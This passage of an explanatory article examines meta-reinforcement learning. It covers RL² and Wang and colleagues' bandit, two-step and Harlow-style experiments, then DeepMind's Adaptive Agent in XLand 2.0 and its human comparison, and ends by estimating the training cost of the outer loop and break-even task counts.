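The experimenters had made this easier by giving the network a separate input for each possible reward, so a reward of 0.3 worked as a label. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* reports results from nearly the same game with the reward given as an ordinary number. The RL² agent still pulled the informative lever first, but it did not consistently use the information it gained. A version that also learned to predict its next observations and rewards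 found the optimal strategy. The original agent's success therefore depended partly on how the reward was presented.

**Levers that change.** In a third family of games, the better lever can switch during the session. In some sessions this happens often and in others rarely, and the agent isn't told which kind it is in. A standard psychological model of learning, the Rescorla–Wagner rule, updates the estimated value V of a lever after each reward r by

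V ← V + α(r − V)

where α is the learning rate. A high α is useful when payoffs change quickly, because old results soon become irrelevant. When payoffs are stable, a low α is better because it averages out chance.

The agent lost less reward than this rule did with its best fixed learning rate, 0.5, and less than UCB and Thompson sampling. When Wang and colleagues fitted the rule to the agent's choices, they found a higher learning rate in sessions where payoffs changed quickly. The outer loop had therefore produced an agent that adjusted its learning speed to the session it was in.

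### Planning and abstract rules

Neuroscientists use the two-step task to distinguish two ways of making decisions. A model-free learner repeats actions that were followed by reward. A model-based learner chooses actions based on the outcomes it expects them to lead to. In Wang and colleagues' version, action A leads to room 1 three times out of four and otherwise to room 2, while action B does the reverse. One room gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and which room is better varies from session to session.

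Suppose the agent chooses B, happens to end up in room 1 and receives a reward. A model-free learner will tend to choose B again, whereas a model-based learner will switch to A, because A leads to room 1 more reliably. Wang and colleagues' agent switched to A, although the algorithm in its outer loop was model-free.

Wang and colleagues doubt that the agent had learned to plan. A model-free learner can show the same pattern if it represents its situation in a suitable way, and they suspect that their network works like this. The chances of reaching each room were also the same in every session, so the outer loop could store them in the weights. During a session, the agent only had to work out which room was better. Alver and Precup (2021) argue in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* that agents like this should be expected to have some form of model, since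 an agent cannot infer which task it is facing without taking into account how actions lead to observations and rewards. Such a model need not involve looking ahead through possible actions.

Wang and colleagues' most striking experiment is based on a study of monkeys that the psychologist Harry Harlow published in 1949. Harlow showed a monkey two unfamiliar objects, one of which covered food. The same object hid the food for a series of choices, while the objects' left and right positions varied at random. He then replaced both objects and started again. After much practice, the monkeys guessed on the first choice with a new pair and were almost always right from the second choice on. They had learned the rule that one object in each pair hides the food, whatever its position.

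In the artificial version, the agent saw two photographs on a simulated screen and turned left or right to select one. The correct photograph gave a reward of 1 and the other a reward of −1, for up to ten choices. The experimenters trained the agent on a set of 1,000 photographs and tested it on another 1,000 that it had never seen. The successful agents learned which photograph was correct from the result of their first choice, even if that choice was wrong, and chose correctly from then on.

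Many training runs failed to reach this level. With the best settings, 43% of runs achieved top performance with a network that had two layers of memory, and 26% did with a simpler network. When the outer loop succeeded, it produced very fast learning, but success depended heavily on the starting weights.

Wang and colleagues also reinterpret a navigation experiment that Mirowski and others at DeepMind had run for a different purpose. The maze stayed the same throughout training, but the goal moved between sessions. A trained agent took about 100 steps to find the goal for the first time and about 30 on later visits. A network without memory showed no such improvement. This task is easier than Duan and colleagues' mazes, because the agent could learn the layout in the outer loop and only had to find the goal in each session.

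### What the networks compute

These experiments measure behaviour, but Mikulik and colleagues, who compared networks with ideal learners, also looked at how the behaviour develops and what the hidden state contains. They trained ten networks on each of their 14 problems. The ten behaved differently early in training but ended up with nearly the same strategy, which was close to ideal. The outer loop is evidently more reliable on problems this small than it was on mazes and photographs. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, a 2025 paper, cites similar findings for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

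The hidden states are weaker evidence, because Mikulik and colleagues could often translate an untrained network's states into those of the ideal learner almost as well as a trained network's. An untrained network of this kind tends to end up in a different state after every different history, so its state is a jumbled record of that history, from which a second network can recover the relevant counts. The stronger evidence is that a trained network's actions also match those of the ideal learner after translation, because training teaches the network to use the information in its states.

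In their reply to reviewers at NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, Mikulik and colleagues reported that networks trained on sessions of 20 steps also did surprisingly well when tested for up to 1,000 steps. This suggests that the networks had learned a general rule for updating and not a set of responses to short histories. However, the researchers limited their claim of near-ideal behaviour to tasks from the training distribution, because there was no theory to predict what would happen outside it.

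The reviewers of Mikulik and colleagues' paper were less impressed by the result itself. One found it not very surprising that a large enough network could find the best policy for such simple games after 100 million training steps. The same reviewer thought that "learning how to learn" was probably just learning a better prior. That would not weaken the reply to the objection from slow learning, because that reply also attributes fast learning to a prior. The meta-review raised a more serious doubt about whether we can learn much about problems that matter from problems simple enough to have a known solution.

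Alver and Precup tried to find out what a network carries over from one attempt to the next. They compared an ordinary RL² agent with one whose memory they erased after every attempt. From the second attempt onwards, they told this agent which task it was facing, to make up for the lost memory. In one test, the original two-lever game from the previous section with ten pulls, both agents reached the best possible average of 9.5. In the other, the target was at one end of a corridor, and both agents searched for it in the first attempt and went directly to it in the second.

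Alver and Precup conclude that the memory of an RL² agent holds a belief about which task it is in. In their experiment, what the agent remembered was as useful as being told the task. The experiment could hardly have shown anything else, since each environment had only two tasks and the agent had nothing more worth remembering. Still, their account fits the Bayesian theory and helps to explain some failures. They cite a simulated four-legged robot that had trained only to run forwards and could not adapt to running backwards. If learning means working out which task in a familiar family one is in, an agent has no good response to a task outside that family.

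### Is this fast learning?

It could be said that an agent of this kind only recognises tasks it already knows, and so does not really learn. This distinction makes little difference in the two-lever game and the corridor, because there are only two possibilities and a single observation shows which is true. Mishra and colleagues make a similar point about simulated robots that must find out which direction or how fast to run. They describe the best strategy there as closer to identifying the task than to a true reinforcement learning algorithm.

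The objection is much weaker for the random decision problems. Their rewards and transitions are drawn from continuous ranges, so no agent could have met the same problem in training. RL² earned an average of 15.6 per attempt in sessions of ten attempts and 19.1 in sessions of 100, while random choice earned 10 in both. The agents were still finding out useful things after the first few attempts. If this counts as recognition, it is recognition among infinitely many possible problems from noisy evidence, which is a fair description of learning.

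To support the possibility claim, an agent must improve from one attempt to the next on held-out tasks while its weights stay fixed. Duan and colleagues' maze agent did this, as did the successful agents in the photograph task. Both learned from reward in the outer loop, and they often improved after a single attempt or choice. The claim in its modest form was therefore already well supported in 2016.

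But these agents learn very few kinds of things quickly. In the mazes, the layout and the target's location change, while the controls, the target's appearance and the goal of reaching it stay the same. In the photograph task, the agent only has to learn which of two pictures is good. A person who picks up a new video game in a few minutes may have to discover what the objects do, which actions are possible and what counts as winning. None of the tasks in these experiments varied in so many ways at once.

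## What did DeepMind's Adaptive Agent achieve?

Bauer, Baumli and colleagues at DeepMind (2023) tried meta-RL on tasks that vary in many more ways than mazes and photographs do. Their Adaptive Agent, or AdA, moves around simulated 3D worlds and has to experiment to find out how the objects there react with one another. They report in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* that, with its weights fixed, AdA learns new tasks of this kind within minutes, about as quickly as human players do.

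### XLand and its hidden rules

AdA's worlds come from XLand, which DeepMind had built for an earlier set of agents. A program generates the terrain of each world and places coloured objects on it. The agent sees the world in first person and receives a goal, such as being near a purple sphere, which is written in a simple formal language. It earns reward while the goal is met.

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained the earlier agents to do well on new XLand games at the first attempt. The final agent earned at least some reward on every test task that people could solve, and it played versions of hide and seek and capture the flag that were very different from its training games. It also tried things until it reached its goal. But the researchers did not train it to improve from one attempt to the next, and they did not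 give it reward as an input. To make an agent much better at one game, they trained its weights for another 100 million steps.

XLand 2.0, the version used for AdA, adds production rules. When a rule's condition becomes true, the objects in the condition disappear and the new objects listed in the rule appear. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube once the sphere and black cube are within a metre of each other.

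A program builds each single-player task as follows:

1. It picks a goal at random, for example to hold a black cube.
2. It adds a chain of one to four rules that the agent must trigger in order to produce the objects in the goal.
3. It places the objects for the first rule in the world, along with up to ten distractors that play no part in the chain.
4. It adds dead-end rules, which use up distractors or objects the agent needs and produce only distractors. Triggering one can make the task unsolvable until the next attempt.
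5. It hides some of the rules from the agent. It may hide a whole rule, one of the objects, or the relation that triggers the rule.

Objects come in four shapes and three colours, and the relations between them include touching, being near, holding and seeing. These parts combine into more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. This number is a poor measure of variety, because two tasks can differ only in the colour of a distractor. AdA trained on tasks from a pool of 25 billion, made by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 sets of goals and rules. The test tasks use combinations of goal and rules that are not in this pool, but are built from the same shapes, colours and relations.

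The hidden rules make learning worthwhile because the agent cannot tell at the start what a task requires. Bauer and colleagues explain on the project's website that four of their hand-written tasks, called Same Signature, look identical to the agent at the first step, with the same world, objects and number of hidden rules. One only requires the agent to bring together two objects of matching colour. Another requires it to trigger three rules, and in a third, two of the three rules are dead ends. Because the solutions differ, no fixed plan could be best for all four tasks.

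### One task from exploration to refinement

In a held-out task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the agent must hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. Under two hidden rules, one pair of objects turns into a black cube if they touch, and another pair vanishes. The pairs share an object, so a wrong guess destroys something the agent needs, and the agent can't earn any reward until the next attempt, when the objects return. The terrain makes the task harder because it has ledges that the agent can drop from but not climb back up.

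Bauer and colleagues show an example in which each attempt lasts 20 seconds. In the first attempt, AdA runs into the dead end and scores 0. In the second, it makes the cube and scores 13. In the third, after only 40 seconds of experience with the task, it reaches the cube by a more efficient route and scores 16. The more efficient route scores higher because AdA earns reward for as long as it holds the cube.

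AdA's average results on this task follow the same course as the recorded run, which the website warns shows a common pattern and not what AdA does every time. When AdA has only one or two attempts, it tries out combinations of objects, and with more attempts it solves the task more often and faster. According to *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, its score in the last of eight attempts is close to that of an agent whose weights had received extra training on the test tasks.

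The team calls this behaviour "hypothesis-driven exploration". The term may be too strong, since an agent that only avoided repeating failed pairs would look much the same. But such an agent would also be learning within the session.

### How AdA works

AdA follows the same basic procedure as RL², with a much larger network and several additions. At each step, the network combines the camera image, the goal, the visible parts of the rules, its last action and reward, and the time and number of attempts left. The result goes into a Transformer-XL, a type of transformer that stores its internal states from earlier steps. Unlike a plain recurrent network, it can retrieve information from individual earlier steps using attention, which weights each stored step by its relevance to the current one.

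AdA's memory reaches back about 1,800 steps. An attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds and AdA acts 7.5 times a second, so the longest attempts take 300 steps, and its memory has just enough room for six of them.

The outer loop uses a reinforcement learning algorithm called Muesli. Besides choosing actions, the network learns a short-range model that predicts its rewards, its return and its own action probabilities for the current step and the next four, which is about half a second ahead. At each of these steps, training reduces three errors:

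- Reward: (r̂ − r)²
- Return: (v̂ − G)²
- Policy: KL(π* ‖ π̂)

The symbols with hats are the model's predictions. They are compared with the reward r the agent received, an estimate G of its return, and a policy π*, which is the current policy shifted towards actions that seem better than average. KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The model does not predict what the world will look like.

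Hoppmann and Scholz present AdA as a descendant of VariBAD, a meta-RL method that explicitly represents the agent's uncertainty about which task it faces. But Bauer and colleagues describe no training objective for identifying the task. If AdA tracks that uncertainty, it presumably learned to do so, as an RL² agent would, because it leads to more reward.

Each training session has between one and six attempts at one task, and AdA receives the number of attempts as an input. (Bauer and colleagues call an attempt a "trial" and a session an "episode", the reverse of Duan and colleagues' usage.) The discount factor of 0.99 also applies across attempts, so a reward in the next attempt counts for less than the same reward in the current one.

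Most tasks in the pool are too easy or too hard for the agent to learn much from at any given time. AdA's curriculum, prioritised level replay, therefore keeps an archive of 1,000 promising tasks and trains the agent only on these. It estimates how much the agent still has to learn about a task from

|r + γv′ − v|

where v is the agent's prediction of its return at one step and v′ its prediction at the next. If the predictions are accurate, this error is small. The curriculum averages it over the last attempt in a session only. Large errors in an early attempt may just mean that the agent is still exploring, while large errors in the last one suggest that it has not yet mastered the task. When a new task has a larger error than the lowest in the archive, it takes that task's place.

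The last addition is distillation. For the first 4 billion of its 100 billion training steps, AdA also learns to match the action probabilities of a teacher, a smaller network with 76 million weights to AdA's 353 million. AdA chooses its own actions during this period, and the teacher's probabilities are computed from the same history. The teacher had learned from reward, with the same algorithm and on the same kinds of task, but without a teacher of its own.

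### Results on 1,000 test tasks

The main test used 1,000 tasks from the same generator, set in new terrain. Rewards on different tasks are hard to compare because some goals take much longer to reach than others. Bauer and colleagues therefore took an earlier copy of AdA, trained its weights on the test tasks until it stopped improving, and recorded the most reward it earned in a final attempt at each task. AdA's score is its own reward in the last attempt of a session divided by this figure. A score of 1 means that AdA did as well within one session as the trained copy, which may still have played some tasks badly.

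AdA scored above 0.8 on 40% of the tasks with one attempt and on 72% with 13. The score it reached on at least 80% of the tasks rose from 0.04 to 0.61. More attempts improved its result on over 80% of the tasks, with especially large gains between the first and second attempts.

AdA also earned some reward at the first attempt on 88% of the tasks, so part of its ability is general skill at XLand rather than learning from one attempt to the next. An otherwise identical agent trained only on single attempts did equally well at the first attempt. Training on longer sessions therefore enabled AdA to improve across attempts without reducing its first-attempt performance.

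Adaptive Agent, which was trained on reward, improved on most of 1,000 held-out tasks, and what it had to find out differed from task to task. This is much broader evidence that reward can select for fast learning than the 2016 experiments provided.

Other methods have performed poorly on similar tasks. Bauer and colleagues cite Alchemy, an earlier set of meta-RL tasks that inspired their production rules, on which an agent with a small transformer did only slightly better than a random strategy. *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) introduced a free version of XLand's goals and hidden rules that uses a flat grid and runs at millions of steps per second. Researchers still use it as a test bed, for example in *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the agent doesn't know the goal or the rules in advance. In *XLand-100B*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024) recorded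 complete learning histories on nearly 30,000 of these grid tasks. They found that common methods for producing agents that learn in memory generalised poorly to new tasks. Their results are not directly comparable with AdA's, because both the worlds and the training differ.

Bauer and colleagues also trained a larger agent on a mixture of single-player tasks and two-player tasks with a shared goal. On almost 90% of held-out tasks, it improved with more attempts. Pairs of these agents learned to divide the work, for instance by passing objects to each other over a wall in the right order. On tasks that one player could solve alone, two copies of the agent did much better than one copy with a partner that acted at random. The researchers take this as a sign of cooperation, but a random partner may also get in the way, which could explain part of the gap.

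### The comparison with people

The generated tasks can be hard for people to understand, so the team wrote 30 single-player tasks by hand for the human comparison. Wrong Pair Disappears is one of them. In others, the player must find a cube at the end of a winding path, or protect a sphere from other spheres that multiply and destroy it on contact.

The study had 100 players, who first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and how XLand works. A person's memory cannot be cleared between sessions, so each player did each of the 30 tasks in only one session, with one, two, three, five or eight attempts. Each player did the tasks in a different order, which averaged out the effects of learning carried over from one task to another. Technical problems caused the loss of 3.4% of sessions, leaving about 19 players for each combination of task and number of attempts.

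The human players had some advantages over AdA. Their screens showed the world at 800 by 600 pixels, while AdA's camera image was 96 by 72, and they had unlimited time before each attempt to read the goal and the visible rules. But they played over a network connection, and some reported lag, which may have lowered their scores in tasks that required quick or precise movement.

On the median task, both AdA and the human players improved with more attempts. AdA's score rose at least as steeply as the players', especially over the first few attempts. To allow for lag and other lasting differences, Bauer and colleagues also rescaled each group's results by subtracting its lowest score and dividing by its highest. AdA's rescaled curve lies above the human one.

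The rescaled curves compare how quickly each group approaches its own best score, so a group can look fast because it stops improving early. Suppose an agent scores 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6 in three attempts, while a person scores 0.2, 0.6 and 1. After rescaling, the agent reaches its maximum at the second attempt and the person is only halfway there, even though their first two scores are the same. The rescaled result is evidence about how quickly AdA improves, but not about how well it plays. The original scores are better evidence of how well it plays, but lag affects them.

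AdA never trained on the 30 tasks, but the researchers used its scores on them to choose its hyperparameters, the training settings that people fix in advance. This gave AdA an advantage on these tasks, though probably a small one, because choosing among a limited number of settings leaves much less room to fit the tasks than training on them would.

A median can also hide large differences between tasks. Both AdA and people improved on most of the 30 tasks, but people solved a few that AdA did not, and vice versa. In Small Workstation, for example, the player has to combine eight objects on top of a tall plateau without knocking any off. With all the rules visible, AdA solved this task and people did not, probably because it requires very fine control.

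### Which parts mattered

To find out what AdA's performance depended on, Bauer and colleagues trained versions that differed in one design choice at a time. One curriculum they compared was a simple filter that accepted a task only if doing nothing earned little reward and the agent's own results varied and were not consistently high.

| Design choice | Versions compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
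| Type of memory | Recurrent network, recurrent network with attention, Transformer-XL | Transformer-XL did best, and adding attention to the recurrent network closed most of the gap |
| Curriculum | Random tasks, simple filter, prioritised level replay | Both curricula did much better than random tasks, and replay did best, especially with many attempts |
| Distillation | Small and large networks, with and without a teacher | The large network did worse than the small one without a teacher, but better with one |
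| Network size | 41 million to 533 million weights | Larger networks did better, especially with more attempts |
| Memory length | 600 to 4,200 steps | Longer memories did better, especially on the tasks with the lowest scores |
| Task pool | 200 million or 25 billion tasks | The larger pool gave higher scores, especially for the larger network |

The team concludes that plain recurrent networks, the kind that Duan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used in 2016, cannot adapt in XLand 2.0. The networks compared all had the same total size, so the type of memory made the difference. The range of tasks on which the outer loop can produce a fast learner evidently depends heavily on the network it trains.

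The agent's scores after five attempts kept rising as its memory grew from 1,800 steps to 4,200, even though five attempts take at most 1,500 steps. The 1,800-step version reaches that far back only indirectly, through stored states that contain traces of earlier ones. Moments stored directly are apparently easier for the network to use.

Distillation also improved performance, though the reason is less clear. The researchers trained a small network for 25 billion steps, then used it to teach a new network of the same size. The student performed much better than a network that had kept training without a teacher, even when they counted the teacher's experience toward the student's total. They suspect that early training leaves a network with poor internal representations, which a new network can avoid by following a competent teacher from the start. Another round of teaching also helped,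 but less.

Larger networks did better after the same number of training steps, but they also need more computation per step. When Bauer and colleagues gave every size the same total amount of computation, a network of 141 million weights, much smaller than the largest, did best. Larger networks also need varied tasks. In a version of XLand 2.0 with only one empty room, making the network larger eventually reduced its scores. But the agents for the empty room also had a different teacher, so the lack of variety may not be the only cause.

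Most of these results come from a single training run for each version. Bauer and colleagues defend this by citing five runs of a 76-million-weight agent, each with different starting weights. The standard deviation of the median scores was at most 0.04. Results varied far more in Wang and colleagues' photograph task, where fewer than half of the runs succeeded. The comparisons used different settings, so they don show which parts matter most. None of them replaced reward with another training signal, so they provide only limited evidence about the attribution claim.

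### Where AdA falls short

In a task called Spacer Tool, the player has to bring two objects close together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it. The solution is to push them with a third object. People solved this task, but AdA did not. According to *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, situations that require using one object to move another are extremely rare in XLand.

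The researchers also had a human expert control AdA's body for the first attempt, as an example, while AdA's memory recorded what happened. AdA took over from the second attempt but still failed at Spacer Tool. Even the copy of AdA that had trained on the test tasks could not solve it.

A demonstration did help on another task, in which the player has to remember that a yellow cube lies to the right. On its own, AdA tended to go left for several attempts in a row without earning any reward. After one demonstration it reliably went right, although it had never trained with demonstrations. This failure therefore came from a mistaken prior that a single clear example could correct, whereas on the first task AdA seems to have lacked a skill that no amount of information about the task could supply.

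AdA also stops improving after a while. It trained on sessions of up to six attempts, and agents trained this way made no further progress after 13 attempts. The team then trained a smaller agent on sessions of up to 24 attempts, with a memory of 7,200 steps, and this agent kept improving in sessions of more than half an hour. Longer training sessions helped even without the longer memory, but lengthening the memory alone did not help. One would expect this from the meta-RL objective, which rewards an agent only for learning that improves its results before the training session ends.

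Another limitation is that AdA does not seem to adjust how it explores to the number of attempts it has left. The network receives this number as an input, so it could in principle play its first attempt differently when it has seven more to come. But when Bauer and colleagues compared first attempts in one-attempt and eight-attempt sessions, the scores were almost identical across the whole range of test tasks.

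A Bayes-optimal learner with eight attempts would sometimes accept a lower score in the first attempt to learn something useful for the other seven. In one of the hand-written tasks, for example, the player can make the goal object by following a series of visible rules, but a hidden rule provides a shortcut. A player with only one attempt should normally use the visible rules, which are certain to work, but a player with eight could do better by looking for the shortcut first.

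AdA could explore well and still get equal scores, because when all the rules are hidden, trying out combinations of objects is the best way both to earn reward now and to gain information for later. Bauer and colleagues say that AdA's behaviour may be optimal for XLand's tasks or may result from a limitation of their training. They point out that AdA learned from the rewards in every attempt, not only the last, and that its discount factor may have led it to give too little weight to later rewards.

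The discount of 0.99 per step greatly reduces the weight of later attempts. When attempts last 20 seconds, or 150 steps, a reward at the same point in the next attempt counts for about 22% (0.99¹⁵⁰) as much as one now, and a reward in the attempt after that counts for about 5%. Rewards at that point in all later attempts together count for about 28%. AdA's training would therefore favour giving up one unit of reward in the first attempt only if this gained more than 3.5 units in every later attempt. Without the discount, a gain of about 0.14 units in each of seven later attempts would be enough. With the discount and 40-second attempts, the required gain rises to about 19 units.

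So even an agent that perfectly maximised AdA's training objective would rarely sacrifice reward for information that only helps in later attempts. The small agent that Wang and colleagues trained on eleven levers did make such a sacrifice when it pulled a low-reward lever to find out which lever gave the most reward. AdA explores well enough to solve most of its tasks, but its results do not show it giving up reward in one attempt to earn more in later ones, so they do not support calling its exploration optimal over a whole session.

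### What "human timescale" means

The phrase "human timescale" refers to the amount of play on a new task. Eight attempts take between 80 seconds and a little over five minutes. Within that time, AdA's median score on 30 hand-written tasks rose at least as steeply as that of people who had already practised in XLand. The comparison covers only the inner loop, excluding both the outer loop's 100 billion steps and whatever the players had learned before the study.

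The phrase also doesn't mean that AdA can do whatever a person can do in five minutes. The human players understood Spacer Tool, which AdA could not solve even after seeing the solution. They could also have switched to a game outside XLand with different controls and a different kind of goal. In every task in the study, AdA had the same body, the same set of actions and a goal in the same formal language.

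## How much experience does the outer loop consume?

RL² and AdA learn new tasks quickly because they have already had a great deal of practice, which the results on new tasks don't include. The published training settings allow a fairly good estimate of how much. RL² used up to a few billion steps. AdA and its teacher together used 125 billion, or about 530 years at AdA's normal speed of play.

### The cost of RL²

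Duan and colleagues list the maximum number of outer-loop updates in each experiment and the batch size, which is the amount of experience used for each update. They don't give a unit for the batch size, but it is probably steps. If so, the upper limits on total experience are as follows.

| Experiment | Updates | Steps per update | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever games | 1,000 | 250,000 | 250 million |
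| Random decision problems | 10,000 | 250,000 | 2.5 billion |
| Mazes | 5,000 | 50,000 | 250 million |

Some runs may have stopped earlier. Each lever pull is one step, so 250 million steps would be 25 million sessions of ten pulls. A person pulling once per second without rest would need almost eight years to finish.

The maze agent trained on the same problems repeatedly, whereas every session of the lever games and decision problems brought a new one. A maze session lasts at most 500 steps, so 250 million steps make at least 500,000 sessions. With only 1,000 training mazes, the agent would have met each one at least 500 times on average.

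### The cost of AdA

The single-player AdA trained for 100 billion steps, after its teacher had trained for 25 billion. According to *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, training both took about five weeks on 64 TPUv3 devices (Google's chips for training neural networks), including one week for the teacher. AdA was still improving when training ended.

At AdA's 7.5 steps per second, this training amounts to:

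- AdA alone: 100 billion ÷ 7.5 = 13.3 billion seconds, or about 420 years
- AdA and its teacher: 125 billion ÷ 7.5 = 16.7 billion seconds, or about 530 years

In the main test, AdA had at most 13 attempts at a new task. If each attempt ran to the maximum length, they would total 3,900 steps, or less than nine minutes. The outer loop used 32 million times as many steps.

The unit is somewhat uncertain because Bauer and colleagues use "steps" and "frames" interchangeably. XLand runs at 30 frames per second and AdA sees only every fourth one, so if the totals are raw frames, the true figures are a quarter as large, about 105 years for AdA and 130 with the teacher. The larger figures are more likely to be right, because the team also reports its networks' computation "per frame", and a network only needs to compute on the frames it sees.

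These totals also leave out the trial runs that the curriculum uses to find useful tasks, because AdA does not train on them. With AdA's settings, the curriculum screened about four new tasks for each one it selected for training. In the experiments on network size, which used a simpler filter, the published computation figures imply that agents took roughly 10% to 30% more steps than they trained on. The total for the final agent also excludes the runs in which the team tried 18 combinations of curriculum settings.

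### Spreading the cost over many tasks

The outer loop has to run only once, so its cost per task falls as the trained agent learns more tasks. Let C be the number of steps in the outer loop, s₀ the number needed to learn one task from scratch, and s₁ the number the trained agent needs. Over N tasks, meta-RL uses C + Ns₁ steps and training from scratch uses Ns₀. The totals are equal when

N = C / (s₀ − s₁)

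Suppose, purely as a hypothetical case, that an ordinary agent needs 10 million steps to learn an XLand task and AdA needs 3,900. Then

N = 125,000,000,000 / (10,000,000 − 3,900) ≈ 12,500

AdA would use fewer steps overall only if it went on to learn more than about 12,500 tasks.

The break-even point depends almost entirely on the guess of 10 million steps per task. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) trains agents for 2 million steps on easy tasks, which would put the break-even point at about 63,000 tasks, and for up to 25 million on a simulated four-legged robot, which would put it at about 5,000. DeepMind's earlier XLand agents needed 100 million steps to become much better at one game. If each task took that many, the break-even point would be 1,250 tasks.

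The formula also assumes that AdA always learns the task well enough. After 13 attempts, AdA scored above 0.8 on 72% of the test tasks. If 0.8 is the required level and an ordinary agent has to take over on the other 28%, the break-even point rises from 12,500 to about 17,400 tasks. It rises further if the new tasks are less like those in training.

And training from scratch may not be the best alternative to meta-training. In the game with five levers and ten pulls, the hand-written algorithm UCB1 earned as much reward as RL² without any training, so no number of later games would make up for the 250 million steps used to train RL².

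Access to the trained agent also matters. XLand is not publicly available, so outside researchers cannot reuse the training that went into AdA. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) used an outer loop to learn an update rule for training other agents. The researchers released the learned rule under an open-source licence, so anyone can use it on new tasks without running the outer loop again.

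### Computation and time

Steps are the right unit for sample efficiency, but someone paying for the training may care more about computation or time. The next table applies these measures to the same hypothetical task of 10 million steps. The agent trained from scratch has a network the size of AdA's teacher.

| Measure | AdA's training | One task from scratch | Break-even number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
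| Steps | 125 billion | 10 million | 12,500 |
| Computation | 2.2 × 10²¹ operations | 4.0 × 10¹⁶ operations | 55,000 |
| Time, if the new task is simulated | 5 weeks | 4 minutes | 12,500 or more |
| Time, if the new task is in the real world | 5 weeks | 15 days | 3 |

**Computation.** AdA's network is nearly five times as large as its teacher's, so each step requires more computation. Bauer and colleagues estimate that a step takes about 17.6 billion operations to choose the action and 3.2 billion to learn from it. They suspect that inefficient software inflates the first figure. If we count only the operations for learning, the break-even point is about 26,000 tasks, which is still twice as many as when we count steps.

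Different methods also need very different amounts of computation per step. In *MINT* (2026), one million steps of training on a simulated robot take about six hours on one graphics processor (GPU). The fastest grid-world software runs a million training steps in about a second. The gap is partly because a robot's physics is harder to simulate, and partly because methods like those in *MINT* store their experience and train on it repeatedly, which needs fewer steps but more computation per step.

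**Time.** AdA and its teacher trained at an average of about 41,000 steps per second, or 5,500 times the normal speed of play, because the simulator ran many copies of the world at once. On the same hardware, an ordinary agent could in principle collect 10 million steps in four minutes. AdA has to make its 13 attempts one after another, since each depends on what it learned in the last. At normal speed, those attempts take up to nine minutes, so AdA would never make up the time spent on its training. Even if they took no time, it would need 12,500 tasks to do so.

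The result is very different if the new task involves a real machine. At 7.5 steps per second, 10 million steps take 15 days. If AdA could train for five weeks in simulation and then learn real tasks in nine minutes each, it would take less total time by the third task than spending 15 days on each. Making the simulation similar enough to reality for this to work is hard, and AdA has shown fast learning only inside XLand.

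Real steps also wear out the robot, and after a failed attempt someone usually has to put every object back by hand, which a simulator can do instantly. Even 1,000 real robots working day and night would need more than six months to collect 125 billion steps. Meta-RL is therefore most attractive when a very large number of simulated steps can replace a small number of real ones. Training an ordinary agent in simulation would also avoid real steps, but only if the designers already knew the new task's rules well enough to simulate it.

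### The number of training tasks

An outer loop also needs many different tasks, and more computing power does not supply them. AdA had a pool of 25 billion tasks but trained on less than 0.2% of them. Each time the curriculum selected a task, AdA made 30 attempts at it, which took at least 2,250 steps, so 100 billion steps allowed at most 44 million selections.

Agents did better with a pool of 25 billion tasks than with one of 200 million. They trained for 25 billion steps, enough for at most 11 million task visits, so neither pool could run out. But the smaller pool combined only 50,000 sets of goals and rules with 4,000 worlds, while the larger one had ten times as many sets and over twelve times as many worlds. An agent using the smaller pool would therefore have met the same rules and terrain much more often. The number of distinct worlds and sets of goals and rules probably mattered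 more than the number of ways to combine them.

Even a simple family of tasks can require many examples. Nikulin and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent has to find two squares on a nine-by-nine grid. The agent began to adapt to new locations only after training on around 2,000 combinations, almost a third of the roughly 6,500 that exist if the order of the squares matters. The largest reinforcement learning data sets at the time contained only hundreds of tasks. Where no program can generate new tasks, the number of tasks may limit training more than the number of steps does.

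**What theory predicts.** Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, calculate how many training tasks are enough to guarantee nearly Bayes-optimal behaviour. Their method treats the training tasks as a sample from an unknown distribution. It estimates that distribution by assuming that tasks close to the sampled ones are also likely, then finds the best policy for the estimate. With n training tasks, the reward lost compared with a Bayes-optimal learner is, with high probability, at most

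K × T × (log n / n)^(α/(2α + d))

Here T is the number of steps in a session, and d is the number of values needed to describe a task. α is between 0 and 1 and is higher for smoother task distributions. K does not depend on n or T.

The number of training tasks needed depends strongly on d. If the agent has to find a goal somewhere on a half-circle, one number, the angle, describes the task, so d is 1. With α = 1, and ignoring the logarithm, halving the bound then takes 8 times as many training tasks. If d is 10, it takes about 4,100 times as many. An earlier bound by Tamar and others was even worse for long sessions, because it grew exponentially with session length.

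For many problems this guarantee is much too pessimistic. Describing one of Duan and colleagues' random decision problems takes 500 numbers, 450 for the transitions and 50 for the average rewards. Halving the bound would then take 2⁵⁰² times as many tasks, yet RL² performed comparably to the best hand-written algorithms after at most 25 million sessions of ten attempts each. An agent can evidently act well without a precise estimate of the whole task distribution.

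Rimon and colleagues point out that many task distributions vary in only a few ways, and they prove a better bound for such cases. The most common benchmarks are among them. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes simulated robots and navigation on a plane as perhaps the most popular benchmarks, but also the narrowest. Rimon and colleagues also found that an existing meta-RL agent did better on new tasks when they trained it on tasks drawn from their estimate of the distribution, so a designer with a limited set of tasks can improve results by adding variations of them.

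*Theoretical Analysis of Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a more favourable rule, in which the error on new tasks shrinks with the square root of the number of training tasks, so four times as many tasks would halve it. But the bound also includes a factor for how complex the task distribution is, so a varied world like XLand may still need many tasks.

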